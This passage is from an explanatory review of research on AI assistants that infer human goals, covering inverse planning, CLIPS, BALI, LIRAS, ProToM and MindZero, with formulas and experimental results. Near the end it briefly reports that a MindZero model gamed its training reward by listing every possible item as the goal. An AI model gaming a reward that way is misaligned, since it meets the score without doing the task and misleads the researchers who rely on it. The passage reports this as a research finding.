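Some of the gap may come from the tick boxes, however. The bonus depended on the Brier score, where lower is better. If a participant is sure that the goal is either blue or yellow and thinks blue has probability $p$, ticking only blue gives an expected score of $2(1-p)$ by the printed formula, while ticking both gems guarantees 0.5. Ticking both is therefore better unless $p$ is above 75%. Someone who shared the model's average confidence of 64% at the start would have done best to tick two gems, and the researchers would have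 recorded 50%. At higher confidence, the recorded figure is too high instead, because someone who is 80% sure does best to tick one gem, which counts as 100%.

Averaging also hides whether people were unsure or disagreed with each other. The average is 50% each for blue and yellow if everyone is torn between them, and also if half the people are sure of blue and half are sure of yellow. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) later raised this problem in a paper about AI benchmarks, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, which recommends comparing models with the whole distribution of human answers. They asked 117 people to rate items from nine benchmarks on a sliding scale, and to say separately how confident they were. On some items, people gave opposite answers with high confidence. Such splits were probably uncommon in the maze experiment, because an even split between two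 gems would give a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, well above the reported 0.150. But the model produces a single set of probabilities, so it can't explain why some participants disagreed with others.

### No language model on its own

None of the comparisons in 2023 tested a language model inferring the goal by itself from a description of the maze. The experiment therefore can't show that the planning algorithm was necessary, or that combining it with a language model works better than using a language model alone. The missing comparison doesn't weaken the finding that the model's inferences resemble people's. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did test a language model, GPT-4V, on its own. It did badly, but later models have done better on similar problems.

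In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were given worked examples of the reasoning, then had to infer a principal's plan from unclear instructions in a similar grid of keys, doors and gems. In one scene, the principal walked towards a blue key and said, "Can you go get the red key?" There were two red keys, one of them behind a blue door. Both language models inferred that the principal meant to unlock a red door as well as the blue one to reach a gem beyond them, while some participants who usually did well got it wrong. A language model may therefore be able to find the goal without a separate planner. This result doesn't show whether its uncertainty would rise and fall with people's. Testing that would require its probabilities for all four gems at every pause.

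## From watching a team to helping a person

The observer in the 2023 model only has to watch, but a robot helper has to act while it is still working out the human's goal. Researchers call this an *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share the objective of reaching the human's goal as efficiently as possible, but only the human knows what the goal is. Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, in which a robot had to guess the recipe, was a small assistance game.

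In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned the observer into a helper called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search*, or CLIPS. Exact solutions to assistance games are intractable in general, as Fisac and colleagues acknowledged, so CLIPS uses a fixed model of the human instead. In this model, the human makes a joint plan, puts some of it into words, and carries out one half, expecting the robot to do the other. The robot then has an ordinary planning problem in which only the goal is hidden.

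The joint plan is more plausible here than it was in 2023 because it now belongs to the human alone, and one person can make a plan for two without the other knowing about it.

### Why the robot can't use the observer's formula

The observer treats both members' movements as evidence of the goal. The assistant should use only the human's. For a single instruction $u$, with $a_1$ for the human's actions, $a_2$ for the robot's and $\pi_g$ for the joint plan that belongs to goal $g$, the two posteriors are:

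$$\text{Observer:}\quad P(g \mid u, a_1, a_2) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau} P(a_{1,\tau} \mid \pi_g)\,P(a_{2,\tau} \mid \pi_g)$$

$$\text{Assistant:}\quad P(g \mid u, a_1, \mathrm{do}(a_2)) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau} P(a_{1,\tau} \mid \pi_g)$$

The $\mathrm{do}$ is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. It marks $a_2$ as the robot's own choice, so the robot can't use it as evidence about the human's goal. The robot's actions still change the maze, and the model accounts for those changes when it scores the human's next move.

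An invented example shows what goes wrong when the robot uses the first formula, the observer's. Two gems are equally likely to be the goal. The human can reach one alone but needs a key from the robot to reach the other. The robot can only wait or walk, and it waits for five turns because it doesn't know which gem to plan for. With the 2023 costs, a robot following the joint plan would wait with a probability of about 0.60 per turn if the human didn't need its help, and about 0.35 if it should be fetching the key. After five turns, the first formula therefore gives 93% to the gem that the human can reach alone. The robot keeps waiting, and each further turn makes it more confident that waiting was right. With the second formula, the robot's own waiting leaves the odds at 50:50.

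### Choosing what to do

Once it has a posterior, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a_{2,t}^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_g P(g \mid u, a_1, \mathrm{do}(a_2))\; C_g(s_t, a)$$

Here $C_g(s_t, a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ if the robot starts with action $a$ in the current state. The robot averages this cost over the goals, weighting each goal by its probability.

In a household simulator called VirtualHome, a human lays three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't give a number. But someone setting the table for two wouldn't have laid a third plate, so the robot should bring three of each. Even if it still gives some probability to a table for four, it can start fetching three forks and three knives because they are useful either way. Zhi-Xuan points out that if the human had asked before laying any plates, the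 robot ought to be unsure how many to bring.

The rule can also make the robot cautious. In one maze with two red doors, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem than to the green one, but the quickest plan for getting the blue gem is to unlock a door that would put the green gem out of reach. The robot instead opens the other door, which leads to both gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a robot that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for it. That robot opened the riskier door 66% of the time.

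However, the rule calculates each cost in the average as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards. It therefore assigns no value to finding out more, and a robot that follows it will never ask a question. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), a feature on Zhi-Xuan's research, says that CLIPS asks for clarification when it is unsure, but the 2024 paper leaves clarifying questions to future work.

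### Allowing for more kinds of human

CLIPS repairs several weaknesses of the 2023 model, which used a single temperature, or noise level, for everyone. CLIPS uses 33 noise levels for each goal and infers from the human's actions which levels fit. It can therefore attribute a few odd steps to an error-prone human, so those steps count less against the true goal.

It also considers four ways the human might want to share the work in the maze. In all four, picking up a key costs the human 5 and the robot 1, so it makes sense for the human to ask for a key even if they could have fetched it sooner themselves. Two of the four give the robot a high cost for unlocking doors, and two double the cost of the human's other actions, except waiting.

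For partial instructions, the model supposes that the human mentions a random selection $c$ of up to three salient actions. It adds up the probability of the sentence over all the selections that could have produced it:

$$P(u \mid \pi_g) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi_g)$$

Someone who needs two red keys may therefore ask for one. In one such test problem, CLIPS fetched both. The selected actions can also include the human's own, so CLIPS can interpret sentences such as "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" Researchers still have to list the salient actions by hand.

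### The test

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 maze problems and 25 household problems. The human usually acts for a while and gives an instruction. The assistant then infers the goal and helps a simulated human finish. For the maze, 100 participants each judged 15 problems. They ticked the gems they thought likely to be the goal and chose which keys or doors the robot should deal with.

The comparison included versions of CLIPS that used only the words or only the actions. It also included GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, and a "literal" assistant, which follows the instruction with the least effort without inferring its purpose. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were correct.

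| Maze problems | Probability of true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgments | Precision of help | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | – | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.39 | – |

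With four gems, a blind guess scores 0.25, so the actions alone were nearly useless. In 2023 they had been enough to identify the gem by the end of a scene, but these problems stop before the human's route reveals the goal. The robot also had to stop learning at that point. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep updating its posterior while it helped, the precision of the actions-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the standard CLIPS. Much of the value of an instruction is therefore that it lets the robot start on the right task sooner.

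The methods ranked in the same order on the household problems, with probabilities of 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for words only and 0.25 for actions only, though no participants judged those problems. NUS Computing's feature reports nearly 97% accuracy for CLIPS, which matches how often it chose the right help in the maze. Its inferences about the goal were less certain, but the robot could often still help correctly because several gems may require the same key. In the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, after the human had taken a poor route, the robot chose the wrong action with high confidence.

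Nobody can repeat the maze test exactly, because OpenAI had withdrawn Curie and the rest of the original GPT-3 family by 4 January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect similar results from davinci-002, another base model, which they used for the household problems.

GPT-4V's score is now out of date. The model had a single still image and no worked examples, and it made up labels for objects and overlooked which gems were behind locked doors. About a year later, Ying, Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 30 two-player mazes in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), and its judgments correlated with people's at 0.81.

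### Goals that nobody listed in advance

CLIPS chooses among four gems or, at most, 12 household tasks. People have more goals than anyone could list. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), using a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and onlookers guess the word. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

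Their algorithm completes the letters the player has stacked into a few plausible words, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the player's moves inefficient. For example, if the player has stacked "ink", one completion might be "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, the algorithm discards "pink", because the player would have to take the T off again to use the P.

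Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the guesses of 100 people. Their main measure was overlap, where 1 means identical, rather than correlation, because two sets of probabilities can correlate well just by both containing many zeros. The algorithm scored 0.35 when it tracked only two words at a time, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every word and 0.30 for completing words without inverse planning. Two halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The margins are small, but it is striking that the model matched people's guesses less closely when it considered every word.

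That game has no instructions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used both words and actions to help a robot infer which dish a person is cooking, when it could be any dish. In their system, BALI, a language model proposes dishes and scores how well each fits what the person has said and done. BALI can also ask a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asks when its uncertainty, divided by the maximum possible for that number of dishes, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after a question and then falls.

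In 967 simulated sessions, BALI without questions took about five unnecessary steps per session, while the methods that used only words or only actions took 11 to 13. Its top guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of the best of those methods. Asking about two questions per session helped far more, raising accuracy to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. But the simulated humans never made mistakes, and the real robot worked with only three people, all from the research group. The robot also needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step.

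### Writing the model on the spot

For each new game, the builders of CLIPS would have to write down the rules and decide what the human might want or believe. LIRAS, the system that Ying and colleagues tested alongside o3, automates much of this. A language model reads the instructions and pictures that a human participant would see, then writes a small program describing the world and the agent in it. A standard inverse planner then calculates the probabilities.

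LIRAS did about as well as o3 on the two-player mazes, with a correlation of 0.78. It did clearly better when the rules changed so that one key opened every door of its colour (0.75 versus 0.52), and on beliefs in the food-truck scenes from Baker and colleagues' 2017 study (0.80 versus 0.52). On some other measures o3 was ahead. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small model that wrote the programs for LIRAS, is a more telling comparison. When it judged the two-player mazes itself, given the same program, the correlation fell to 0.53. Gemini could describe the situation well enough but was much worse at reasoning about it.

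LIRAS still needs a lot of help. Ying and colleagues had to specify the possible actions, and the system reads each picture one grid cell at a time.

### An observer that gives advice

*ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns to the onlooker but lets it speak. Two players with separate goals share a maze or a kitchen, and the onlooker suggests ways for one to help the other. It can't treat the players as one mind, so it infers each player's goal separately. In the kitchen, where players see only the room they are in, it also tracks what each may believe.

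For every message it could send, ProToM estimates how many steps the message would save the pair, averaged over their possible goals. It sends a message only if the saving is large enough and the player probably wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. In the 2025 preprint, Bortoletto and colleagues report that simulated players in the maze always succeeded with ProToM's advice and finished 52% faster than without any. ProToM sent an average of 0.7 messages per game. With o3 as the adviser, the players succeeded 95% of the time and were 16% faster.

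Eighteen people then played the kitchen game in pairs. All the pairs succeeded with ProToM, while GPT-4o's advice led to success in 66% of games and made people slower than they were with no advice. Bortoletto and colleagues had to leave out o3 because it took 49 seconds per step. The experiment therefore tested only advisers fast enough to keep up with the game, and a slower model might well have given better advice than GPT-4o.

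### Inference in a single pass

Speed is the main concern of Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*. They argue that explicit inverse planning either costs too much computation in complex tasks or makes strong assumptions about how people behave, and they include CLIPS in this criticism. Their alternative is to train a small language model to give the answer directly. The model sees what the human has done, writes down several possible goals $m_i$, and assigns each a probability $q_i$. Its reward in training is

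$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big(P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum rewards assigning probability to goals that are plausible and explain the human's actions $a$. The second discourages assigning all the probability to one goal. Suppose there are two goals for which $P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)$ is 0.08 and 0.02. The reward is −2.53 if the model assigns all the probability to the first goal or splits it evenly, and −2.30 if it assigns 80% to the first and 20% to the second. Bayes' rule gives the same 80/20 split, and no other split has a higher reward. Training therefore pushes the model towards the probabilities that explicit inference would have produced, without anyone having to label the true goals.

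In a grid world where a human brings two coloured blocks together, a helper using MindZero sped up the task by 23% to 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked up a block. In simulated household tasks, the best speedups were 19.1% for MindZero, 17.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% for GPT-5.2. Twelve people who did household tasks with a helper were 19.7% faster with MindZero and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended reasoning because a helper has to respond in real time, so the results don't show what those models could infer with more time for reasoning.

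Zhi-Xuan has argued for keeping the model of the user explicit. Zhi-Xuan writes that an assistant that maintains a coherent model of the world and its user can give instructions a well-defined meaning, make plans with guarantees of correctness, and stay suitably unsure about what the user wants. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan calls this "rational AI engineering" and holds that it makes assistance much more reliable than a language model can on its own.

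The complaint about speed seems only partly fair to this approach. Zhi-Xuan reports that an earlier planner-based system for inferring goals from actions handled 10 to 75 actions a second on one processor, and the long delays in BALI came from repeated calls to language models. Zhang and colleagues left two slower methods out of their assistance tests and didn't run CLIPS, so nobody knows how it would have compared. Their complaint about scale is stronger, because someone had to supply the planner, the costs and the list of goals before CLIPS could run.

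MindZero is partly transparent because it lists possible goals and their probabilities. But a researcher who doubts one of those probabilities can't trace it back to a plan or a sentence score, which they could do with CLIPS. Training can also go wrong in ways that are hard to spot from the output. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could earn a high score for explaining the human's actions by including every possible item in the goal, so they had to add a check on whether goals were plausible.

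A planner can guarantee that a plan reaches the goal it was given, but not that the goal is the right one. In its one failure in the maze, CLIPS made a sound plan for the wrong gem. The two approaches also overlap. In the grid world, an explicit planner supplied the reward used to train MindZero, and the same planner could check the trained model's guesses whenever there was time to run it.
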